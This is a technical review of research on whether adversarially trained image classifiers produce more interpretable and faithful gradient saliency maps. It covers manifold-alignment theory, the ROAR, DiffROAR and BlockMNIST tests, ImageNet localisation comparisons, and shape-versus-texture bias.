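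*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) tracks the energy through 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attack finds high-energy images close to real ones, and the weight update then lowers their energy. This makes the energy flat around real images, whereas in a standard classifier it is sharp. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes energy-based training of a density model as giving low energy to training images and high energy to improbable ones, including adversarial examples. Adversarial training instead lowers the energy of adversarial examples. A flat energy also shows only that the gradient is small, not that it points in the direction of the true data score.

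### Measuring the distance to the manifold

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested more directly whether adversarial training brings gradients closer to the set of natural images. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained against $\ell_2$ perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4 and $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. For CIFAR-10, they used $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.6 and $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so these budgets are twice what they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

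They approximated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (10 for the greyscale datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10) and whose decoder rebuilds an image from the list. The VAE-GAN has learnt to rebuild natural images, so the Euclidean distance between an image and its rebuilt version estimates how far the image lies from the manifold. The researchers attacked every network with an $\ell_2$ budget of 12 and measured this distance only for the attacked images that changed the network's prediction.

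On all three datasets, adversarial examples for robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for standard networks. Stronger attacks in training brought them closer still. But a budget of 12 is 7.5 times the largest $\ell_2$ budget in the CIFAR-10 training. The distances therefore describe where a long attack ends, and the gradient of the original image determines only its first step. The VAE-GAN also can't preserve much fine detail in ten numbers, so any finely patterned change will look far from the manifold. The result may therefore partly reflect smoother perturbations for robust networks.

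Kim and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the two-pixel example. They suggest that a standard network's decision boundary is tilted along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. Without the tilt, the loss gradient, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary, would lie along the manifold. They tested this on two elongated clouds of 3,000 points each in a plane. The standard network's boundary was tilted, and adversarial training reduced the tilt with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and reduced it further with a budget of 0.5. They present the explanation as a conjecture for image networks, and a two-dimensional test shows little more than that the mechanism is possible.

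### Better maps from less accurate networks

Kim and colleagues also measured the quality of the gradients without relying on their appearance. In a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), they used gradient maps to rank the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image by importance, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant value, and trained new networks on the altered images. If the removed pixels were informative, the new networks should be less accurate. Keep and Retrain (KAR) removes the least important pixels instead, so accuracy should fall only a little if the map is good. They averaged the accuracy of three new networks at each percentage. A map's score was the area over the ROAR curve, or under the KAR curve, minus the corresponding area for a random ranking.

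The training budgets rose from 0 to 1.6 in steps of 0.08 for $\ell_2$ attacks, and from 0 to a stated maximum of 0.4 in steps of 0.002 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The 0.4 is probably a slip for 0.04, which would give the same number of steps as for $\ell_2$. Stronger training attacks generally went with better scores, except for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks under KAR. Multiplying the gradient by the image improved the scores further. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks did relatively well under ROAR, and those trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did relatively well under KAR. Kim and colleagues connect this with the look of the maps, which were smooth after $\ell_2$ training but sparse and broken up after $\ell_\infty$ training.

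The scores fell almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images rose, with the same exception. All these networks were small, and the standard one was only 73.6% accurate, so the trade-off may be different for larger networks.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new networks learn from scratch which pixels predict the label. The score therefore depends on how informative the removed pixels are in general. If a network classified ships by the water around them but its map marked the ship, the map could still score well on ROAR. This evidence is not enough to support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the gradient better reflects the network's internal representation.

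### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, develop the account in most detail. They take a network output $f$, add random noise $u$ to an image $x$, and let $u_{\text{off}}$ be the part of the noise perpendicular to the tangent space. A network is $\rho$-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\right)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x + u) - f(x)\right)^2\right]} \le \rho.$$

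A small $\rho$ means the unnatural part of the noise causes little of the change in the output. In the two-pixel example, $\rho$ is 0.96 for the weights (1, 10) and zero for the weights (1.98, 0.198).

They prove that, as the noise becomes very small, this ratio approaches the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. This is because small noise $u$ changes the output by about $\langle \nabla f(x), u\rangle$, whose mean square is the noise variance times $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. When the noise is perpendicular to the tangent space, only the perpendicular part of the gradient contributes. Off-manifold robustness and a gradient along the manifold are therefore the same property, and the theorem doesn't explain why a network would have it.

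### What the best possible classifier would do

For that, Srinivas and colleagues turn to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true density of images in every class and computes the exact probability of each class from these densities. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

Every term on the right is the data score of some class, so the gradient is a combination of natural directions. The subtraction also removes whatever the classes have in common. Suppose the classifier assigns 90% probability to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and brightening a patch of grass raises the log density by 0.3 for either animal. The grass contributes 0.3 − (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0. A change to the ear that raises the log density by 0.5 for cats and lowers it by 0.5 for dogs contributes 0.5 − (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5) =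 0.1.

Srinivas and colleagues call the informative pixels the signal and the rest the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels statistically independent of the label. They prove that the Bayes-optimal gradient lies on the signal manifold, the set of natural variations of the signal pixels alone. They hypothesize that a gradient looks meaningful to people if and only if it lies on this manifold.

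This separation requires backgrounds that reveal nothing about the class. If cows usually stand on grass and ships float on water, grass and water count as signal. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many diverse classes there may be no distractor, and that ordinary MNIST has none. Silhouettes are also a problem, because cutting a cat out of a photograph leaves a cat-shaped hole that reveals the class. A mask that satisfies the definition would have to cover some of the background too, so even a perfect classifier's "signal" wouldn't end exactly at the object's outline.

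Bayes optimality also doesn't constrain a classifier on unnatural images without a further assumption. Off the manifold, every class has zero density, so the formula is undefined. Both two-pixel classifiers could be optimal for natural images. Srinivas and colleagues therefore assume a slightly noisy version of the data, so that the densities are defined everywhere. The robustness of the ideal classifier depends on this choice.

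### Why a uniform penalty might act unevenly

Robust training doesn't distinguish natural from unnatural directions. Srinivas and colleagues compared three objectives on CIFAR-10, each at many strengths: a penalty $\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$ on the gradient, randomised smoothing, which here means training on images with added Gaussian noise, and adversarial training with $\ell_2$ budgets. (A fourth, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and noisy images, appears in their supplementary results.)

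For the gradient penalty, Srinivas and colleagues give an informal argument but no proof for deep networks. The squared length of the gradient is the sum of its squared parts on and off the manifold. To classify natural images correctly, the network needs some sensitivity to natural changes, so shrinking the on-manifold part eventually raises the ordinary loss. Shrinking the off-manifold part does not. This holds exactly for the two-pixel classifiers, which agree on the score of every natural image, but the one with weights (1.98, 0.198) has a weight vector one-fifth as long and therefore a far smaller penalty.

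*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), however, uses the energy reading to argue that such a penalty on the gradient for one class smooths only the density linked to that class. The network may then still rely on fragile features specific to the class.

Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity on CIFAR-10 by training an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images as the VAE-GAN does, and using it to estimate 128 tangent directions at each image. They then added noise of a fixed length, either within these directions (on-manifold) or perpendicular to them (off-manifold). Standard networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise. Under all three objectives, stronger training at first reduced only off-manifold sensitivity, which fell below on-manifold sensitivity. At greater strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and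 accuracy dropped steeply along with it.

This pattern agrees well with the informal argument, but it doesn't show that a robust network's gradient lies mostly on the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 2,944 directions are perpendicular to the 128 tangent ones. A gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the manifold. A network with such a gradient would still be equally sensitive to both kinds of noise, because noise of a fixed length is spread more thinly over 2,944 directions than over 128. An off-manifold sensitivity below the on-manifold one therefore only shows that the gradient lies closer to the manifold than a random direction would.

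Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, directly measured the share of the gradient within the tangent space. In one comparison, the share was 0.68 for the robust network and 0.31 for the standard one, so even the robust network's gradient had a substantial part outside the tangent space. Training with $\ell_2$ attacks raised the share in all their tasks.

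### The peak at moderate robustness

Srinivas and colleagues then compared gradients with an estimate of the data score. They obtained it from a diffusion model, a generator that has learnt to remove noise from images. If $D(x, \sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the estimated score is

$$\frac{D(x, \sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

If denoising at $\sigma = 0.5$ darkens a pixel by 0.1, for example, its score is −0.1/0.25 = −0.4. The noise level was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images. The researchers compared each gradient with the score using LPIPS, which passes two pictures through AlexNet and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. Its results agree well with people's judgements of similarity.

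On CIFAR-10, the gradients' similarity to the score rose with training strength up to an intermediate level and then declined, for all three objectives. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but still sensitive to changes off the data manifold, and their gradients look noisy. "Bayes-aligned" networks are accurate and robust off the manifold, and their gradients most resemble the score. Excessively robust networks are also insensitive to natural changes, so they lose accuracy and their maps deteriorate. Adversarially trained networks showed the same rise and fall on ImageNet-64. On full-size ImageNet, the researchers observed only the rise, but they used existing robust ResNet-18s, none of which were excessively robust.

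The curves for CIFAR-10 cover ten random seeds, so the peak is unlikely to be an accident of training. A more robust network therefore doesn't necessarily have a better map. This may also be why Margeloiu and colleagues' skin-lesion maps became noisy again at $\ell_2$ budgets of about 8. Kim and colleagues found no such general decline in their scores, perhaps because their largest $\ell_2$ budget was only 1.6, or because retraining accuracy and resemblance to the score are different things. In their experiments, better gradients came with lower accuracy almost from the start, whereas Srinivas and colleagues found the best-looking gradients in networks that were still accurate.

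This benchmark has two weaknesses. First, Srinivas and colleagues chose the noise levels that gave the best-looking scores, although they did so before comparing any gradients. Second, a denoiser that expects heavy noise will tend to smooth away fine detail even in a clean photograph, and the difference between a photograph and its smoothed version consists largely of edges. A network's gradient could therefore resemble the score because both emphasise edges, even if the network doesn't model the density of images.

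More importantly, the score covers the whole photograph, while the theory predicts a gradient that leaves out the distractor. Srinivas and colleagues use the score as a proxy for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody has, because both lie on the same data manifold. But a map that marked only the cat would differ from the score wherever the score had structure in the background. The peak therefore shows where gradients look most like natural image structure, not where they best isolate the object.

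### Noise on the letter A

Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal hypothesis separately, with images in which they knew which part was the distractor. Each image was 56 by 28 pixels and contained an MNIST digit with the letter "A" placed at random above or below it. The letter was the same in every image, so it revealed nothing about the digit. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another adversarially, with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 4 or 8 chosen at random and ten PGD steps. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8 would let an attacker turn 64 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a new stroke.

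They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how much the networks' outputs changed. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit. The difference was much larger for the robust network, and its gradient maps looked meaningful. The setup follows *Do Input Gradients Highlight* (2021), which combined digits with uninformative blocks and found that robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digits.

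The letter has edges as sharp as the digit's, so this is better evidence that robust networks ignore irrelevant contours than a photograph of a single object would be. But it is also an easy case, because a network can learn to ignore one fixed letter much more easily than varied real backgrounds, which often help predict the class.

### Natural changes and edges

The off-manifold account may explain the contours that alignment and sparsity do not. When an object moves or changes shape slightly, the pixels at its edges change most. If a row of pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and the bright area grows by one pixel to the left, the row becomes 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, and only the pixel at the edge changes. A gradient made up of such natural changes would be concentrated on edges. This follows from the geometry of images, but none of these studies tested whether it explains the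 contours in robust networks' maps.

Lying on the image manifold would not make a gradient favour the object's edges, because variations in lighting, texture and the positions of background objects also lie along that manifold. A gradient could follow these variations and look natural while marking nothing that belongs to the object. Only the stricter hypothesis, that robust gradients lie on the signal manifold, excludes irrelevant edges. The hairs that dominated some of Margeloiu and colleagues' robust maps are evidence against this hypothesis, unless the hairs were correlated with the diagnosis.

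## Does a contour in the map show what the network used?

When a robust network's map follows the hairs across a skin lesion, the hairs may have affected the diagnosis, or the map may have picked up a strong edge that made no difference. The map looks the same in both cases, so examining it more closely doesn't show which is true.

### Removing pixels

Most tests of faithfulness rank pixels by their importance in the map and then remove some. The Deletion test sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a small batch at a time, and records the probability of the class after each batch. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The Insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

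In both tests, the network may be reacting to an unnatural image rather than to the loss of the marked pixels, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. A pixel value of zero can also carry meaning. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of a matchstick, in which zeros look like darkness.

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Kim and colleagues used, avoids this problem by training new networks on the masked images, but it relies on the new networks learning to use the same features as the original network.

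### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, argue that one can't judge a ranking by its top pixels alone, because the bottom pixels might be just as informative. Their score, DiffROAR, compares the two. For each image, they rank the pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then make one version of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with zeros everywhere else. The predictive power of a version is the best test accuracy that a network of architecture $M$ can reach after training on it. For a ranking $A$,

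$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(A,k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M\big(A_k^{\text{top}}\big) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M\big(A_k^{\text{bot}}\big).$$

If new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 55% with the bottom tenth, the score is 0.15. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful to a new network for predicting the class than those with the smallest.

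Shah and colleagues computed the score for values of $k$ from 5% to 100%, averaging over five runs. The datasets were SVHN (photographed house numbers), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes). They used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks without convolutions, with two hidden layers for SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-10.

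The standard networks' results varied across datasets. On SVHN, the score was positive at every level below 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, the score was negative when less than about 40% of the pixels remained.

The robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training with a larger budget, whether $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, raised the scores further. On SVHN with a tenth of the pixels, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 higher than the standard network. With only 5% of the pixels and a training budget of 2/255, the top pixels gave about 40 percentage points more accuracy than the bottom ones. Three other architectures gave a similar result on CIFAR-10 when a fifth of the pixels remained:

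| Network (CIFAR-10, 20% of pixels kept) | DiffROAR, standard | DiffROAR, robust ($\ell_\infty$ budget 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | about −0.05 | about 0.15 |
| Inception-v3 | about 0.02 | about 0.15 |
| VGG-11 | about 0.01 | about 0.15 |

The difference also appeared with loss gradients, with other training settings for the new networks, and with random noise in place of the zeros. Discarding the gradient's sign explains part of the standard networks' poor results. When Shah and colleagues multiplied each pixel's gradient by the sign of the pixel's value, a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better at low $k$, though still worse than the robust networks. They also ruled out initial random weights as the source of the noise in standard maps, since gradients before and after training were practically uncorrelated on all four datasets.

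### What retraining leaves open

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is its assumption of similar features. That assumption is especially doubtful here, because a standard and a robust network with the same architecture may rely on different features. An unfaithful map can score well under ROAR if it marks informative pixels. A map that correctly marks a pattern the standard network relies on will also get a poor score if the pattern is too faint for new networks to learn from the few pixels that remain.

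The shape of the mask may also reveal the class. If a robust network's map traces a pair of trousers, the pattern of kept and missing pixels traces them too, and a new network could recognise the trousers even if the kept pixels held no useful values. Filling the missing pixels with noise instead of zeros makes the pattern harder to see but doesn't remove it. A readable map could therefore score highly partly because it is readable, an effect that a test of faithfulness should exclude.

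Shah and colleagues also ran the test without retraining, which avoids both problems. For the ResNets, the robust networks' rankings again passed and the standard networks' failed. For the MLPs, the rankings from both robust and standard networks passed. Shah and colleagues consider this version unreliable, especially when few pixels remain, because the original networks were never trained on images with pixels removed.

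### A digit and a decoy

Nobody knows for certain which pixels in a photograph a network ought to use, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which this is known. Each image has two 28 by 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. The signal block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block holds a square pattern of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, which is the same in both classes. The order of the blocks is random.

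Standard and robust networks all classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the null block, almost every prediction stayed the same. A map that marks pixels by their relevance to the prediction should therefore mark the digit and not the null block.

The gradients of the standard MLP and ResNet-18 marked both blocks, while those of robust versions, trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 2 and 4, marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block, and found far fewer for the robust networks. The contrast also appeared with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7 (where the robust training used an $\ell_\infty$ budget), and with all ten digits.

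It also occurred with methods other than plain gradients. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all marked the null block for standard networks. For robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation did, and only on the ResNet.

The occlusion result makes the maps of standard networks harder to judge. Occlusion doesn't use gradients. If covering part of the null block changes a standard network's output, that output depends on the null block to some degree, even if the winning class stays the same. The standard network's map would then be partly right, and the robust network's map would look cleaner because its output doesn't depend on the pattern.

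### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues suspected that a standard network's gradient marks the null block because the digit occupies that position in half of the training images. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where informative features occur in other images.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. Standard networks trained on these images had gradients that marked only the digit, although the pattern below looked the same as before. The networks had also learnt to rely on the digit's position, and when it was moved to the bottom, their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, hardly better than guessing. This happened even with convolutional networks, which people often expect to recognise an object wherever it is.

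The gradient may be correct even when it shows feature leakage. It describes how the score would change if the pixels changed, and drawing part of a 1 in the null block may well change the score. Shah and colleagues grant that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight. They object that viewers usually want to know which parts of the existing image mattered, and will take marks in the null block to mean that the pattern already there mattered.

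### Ten numbers instead of an image

To prove that leakage can occur, Shah and colleagues used a much simpler version of the dataset. In its simplest form, each "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, equal to the label, and the other nine are zero. The last five, which are always zero, correspond to parts of the picture where no digit ever appears.

A classifier can solve this by adding up the first five numbers and taking the sign. Its gradient is then equally large at all five positions, whichever one holds the signal. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If standard training of such a network converges, it ends at a classifier with the largest possible margin, which keeps the least certain example as far as possible from a wrong answer for a given total weight. Shah and colleagues prove that one such classifier has a gradient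 that is equal at the first five positions and zero at the last five. The proof also covers longer lists, blocks of several numbers and a little noise. It doesn't rule out other classifiers with the same margin and a different gradient, but real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as predicted.

Adding up the numbers works badly under attack. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower each of the five numbers by 0.35. If the signal is +1, the sum falls from 1 to 1 − 1.75 = −0.75, and the answer flips. A classifier that ignores small values does better. Let it compute

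$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big[\max(0,\,3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i - 1)\Big].$$

A clean image with a signal of +1 scores 2. After the attack, the signal is 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while each of the other four numbers is −0.35 and subtracts 0.05, so the score is still positive at 0.75. On the clean image, the gradient is 3 at the signal and zero at the four empty positions, because those positions lie below the threshold and their units are inactive.

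Shah and colleagues conjecture, but could not prove, that adversarial training leads to a classifier of this form when the budget is close to 0.5. They do prove that such a classifier's gradient marks only the signal. In their experiments, the robust networks' gradients singled out the signal, and the units had mostly negative biases, as the thresholds require. This plausibly explains why robustness suppresses leakage, though only for lists of ten numbers.

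### From digits to photographs

BlockMNIST is the cleanest available test of whether a gradient distinguishes a shape that matters from one that doesn't. The robust networks' gradients highlighted the digit but not the square, whereas an untrained edge detector would have highlighted both. This is good evidence that these networks' gradients do more than detect edges.

The result is hard to generalize to photographs. Like the fixed letter "A" in Srinivas and colleagues' images, the decoy is much easier to ignore than a real background. A robust network's saliency map might also highlight a cat and not the sofa even if the network used only the cat's fur. BlockMNIST can't test for this because its digits have no texture.

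### Twelve networks and nine kinds of map

Nourelahi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on photographs. They tested five architectures trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, plus two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses both ordinary and adversarial images. The robust networks were much less accurate on unaltered photographs. For ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 56.3%, while accuracy under attack rose from 0.4% to 36.1%.

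They tested nine ways of making a map. Three use pixel-level gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution across many combinations of present and absent pixels. CAM and Grad-CAM use the last convolutional layer. The other four, RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation, cover or blur parts of the image and measure how the output changes. For each pair of networks, the main results come from 2,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly. Each photograph had a single marked object that filled at most half of the frame.

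Two of the measures test whether a map locates the object. In the Pointing Game, a map succeeds if its highest point lies inside the box people have drawn around the object. The box-overlap measure uses a second box, drawn around the map's bright region, and counts a success if the two boxes' shared area is more than half of their combined area. The table gives these results and the Deletion scores for ResNet-50.

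| Map | Pointing Game, standard (%) | Pointing Game, robust (%) | Box overlap, standard (%) | Box overlap, robust (%) | Deletion, standard (lower = better) | Deletion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 64.5 | 86.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 | 0.125 | 0.078 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.3 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| SHAP | 74.1 | 87.4 | 36.3 | 52.2 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| CAM | 92.0 | 92.0 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 0.115 | 0.056 |
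| Grad-CAM | 92.0 | 92.0 | 66.1 | 67.2 | 0.115 | 0.056 |
| RISE | 93.2 | 92.1 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 81.1 | 78.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 0.108 | 0.042 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.7 | 64.0 | 33.5 | 30.9 | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.3 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 0.122 | 0.057 |

Robust networks did significantly better on both measures of location with gradient maps, but not with the other maps. The size of the gain depended on the architecture. With the plain gradient, Pointing Game scores rose by about 20 percentage points or more for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but only about three for AlexNet. With integrated gradients, AlexNet's box overlap worsened from 43.9% to 36.7%.

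The four methods that alter the image showed no overall difference between robust and standard networks, but individual methods gave opposite results. With RISE, the robust network had better box overlap in all five architectures, by as much as 18 points for GoogLeNet. With Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation, the robust network had worse overlap in all five. When Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 random photographs, including ones that the networks misclassified, the standard networks did better overall with these four methods.

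The AdvProp networks were slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet-50, and their plain gradients scored 73.2% and 75.6% in the Pointing Game, between the standard and the robust network. Gradients can therefore be better placed without a loss of accuracy, although the robust network, whose gradients were best placed, was much less accurate than the standard one.

Like Margeloiu and colleagues' visual coherence, both measures depend on the assumption that the network uses the object, so location is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Objects also tend to be near the centre, and on ImageNet as a whole a Gaussian blob gets about 52% for box overlap. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore left out photographs with large objects.

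For the standard ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and RISE, which don't rely on pixel gradients, put their highest point on the object over 90% of the time, while the plain gradient does so only 64.5% of the time. RISE works by covering parts of the image, and its results suggest that the region that matters most to the standard network is usually on the object. If so, the plain gradient often points to the wrong place. On this evidence, adversarial training makes the gradient better at showing which regions the network uses, without changing those regions much.

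### Confidence explains the Deletion scores

Robust networks scored better than standard ones on Deletion and worse on Insertion with every type of map. On ResNet-50, the Insertion score for the plain gradient fell from 0.585 with the standard network to 0.500 with the robust one, and the score for Grad-CAM fell from 0.800 to 0.466. A map can hardly be both more and less faithful, and Nourelahi and colleagues traced the conflict to the networks' confidence. On the test photographs, the standard ResNet-50 gave its answer an average probability of 0.89, while the robust one gave 0.56. Lower probabilities reduce the area under the curve, which improves the Deletion score and worsens the Insertion score.

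Across networks, average confidence and average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. For one photograph of a pay phone, the CAM maps of the standard and the robust GoogLeNet looked alike, but the robust network's map scored better on Deletion and the standard network's map scored better on Insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

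Dividing each score by the network's average confidence gives a rough correction. For the plain gradient, the Deletion scores become 0.140 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.139 for the robust one, so the robust network's advantage disappears. The Insertion scores become 0.66 and 0.89, which now favours the robust network. For Grad-CAM, the corrected Deletion scores still favour the robust network (0.100 against 0.129), and the Insertion scores still favour the standard one (0.90 against 0.83). The correction is too crude to settle the comparison, but it shows that the differences in raw scores mostly reflect the networks' confidence rather than their maps.

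### Informative pixels or decisive ones?

The evidence favoring robust networks is strongest for the plain gradient. On photographs, a robust network's gradient marks more informative pixels, as measured by DiffROAR, and falls on the object more often than a standard network's. On BlockMNIST, it does not highlight the decoy. Integrated gradients and SHAP maps are also better placed in robust networks, for most architectures. The evidence is weaker for Grad-CAM maps, which were already well placed in most standard networks, and mixed for maps made by covering or blurring the image.

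Bhusal and colleagues (2026), however, found hardly any improvement for the plain gradient on ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels and doesn't retrain the network. This may be because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the marked pixels, while ROAD measures how the original network's output changes when they are removed. A robust network's gradient could mark highly informative pixels and still predict that change poorly, particularly if the network can use other parts of the object instead. ROAD also has weaknesses, but for now there is better evidence that robust gradients mark informative pixels than that they mark the pixels the network's decision depends on.

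The more recent theory doesn't settle this either, because Lunk and colleagues measured how sparse the gradients are, not whether they are faithful. These tests also don't single out contours. They remove the highest-ranked pixels, whether these lie on an animal's silhouette, in its fur or around its eye. A test of whether the contour itself matters would have to remove the pixels along it, separately remove the same number of high-ranked pixels from inside the object, and compare how the same network's output changes.

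## Do robust networks recognise objects by shape rather than texture?

Images that separate shape from texture can show whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or by its fur.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the common assumption that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by learning increasingly complex shapes. They used style transfer to give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave the result a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% of being a black swan. People mostly go by shape in such pictures.

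The cue-conflict test uses 1,280 images of this kind from 16 broad classes. If a network gives $n_s$ of them the class of the shape and $n_t$ the class of the texture, its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias excludes images that the network assigns to neither the shape class nor the texture class. If a network assigns 200 images to the shape class, 600 to the texture class and 480 to other classes, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%.

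Standard CNNs have a low shape bias, but their architecture doesn't make this inevitable. The same ResNet-50 architecture learnt to classify objects by shape when Geirhos and colleagues trained it on Stylized ImageNet, where texture is unrelated to class.

### Destroying the texture or the shape

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether adversarial training has a similar effect. They trained eleven ResNet-18s on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Caltech-256 (about 30,000 photographs in 257 categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels). Nine of the eleven were adversarially trained, with various budgets and attacks. The other two were standard networks, one of which they left underfitted so that it was about as inaccurate on unaltered images as some of the robust ones.

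The robust networks' SmoothGrad maps, averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image, were sparser than the standard network's and followed the object's contours, even on stylised images. The standard network's map of a dog stayed noisy even when the picture was almost pure black and white. Plain gradients were noisier for all the networks, especially the standard and underfitted ones, so low accuracy alone doesn't produce contours. Some kinds of adversarial training don't either. A network trained against small geometric distortions, instead of changes to pixel values, had maps much closer to the standard network's.

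They then measured accuracy on three kinds of altered test image, none of which the networks had seen in training. Stylising replaces the textures. Saturating pushes each pixel value $v$ towards black or white:

$$v \mapsto \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p} + \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $p = 2$ the image is unchanged. A slightly light pixel with value 0.6 becomes 0.83 at $p = 8$ and 0.998 at $p = 1024$, where the image loses its shading but keeps most contours. Shuffling cuts the image into a grid of patches and rearranges them, which preserves local texture but destroys the overall shape.

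The table gives accuracies in per cent. Except in the column for unaltered images, each accuracy is calculated only on images that the network classified correctly before they were altered.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | Stylised | Saturated ($p = 1024$) | Shuffled, 2×2 | Shuffled, 4×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 83.3 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 84.8 | 51.5 |
| | Standard, underfitted | 69.0 | 9.8 | 23.1 | 75.6 | 33.4 |
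| | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 79.1 | 22.1 | 34.8 | 78.1 | 35.0 |
| | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 66.4 | 19.8 | 51.9 | 58.1 | 20.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 72.0 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 66.7 | 24.9 |
| | Standard, underfitted | 60.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 59.2 | 23.6 |
| | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 1/255 | 69.4 | 18.3 | 10.8 | 60.2 | 23.2 |
| | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 54.4 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 41.1 | 16.1 |

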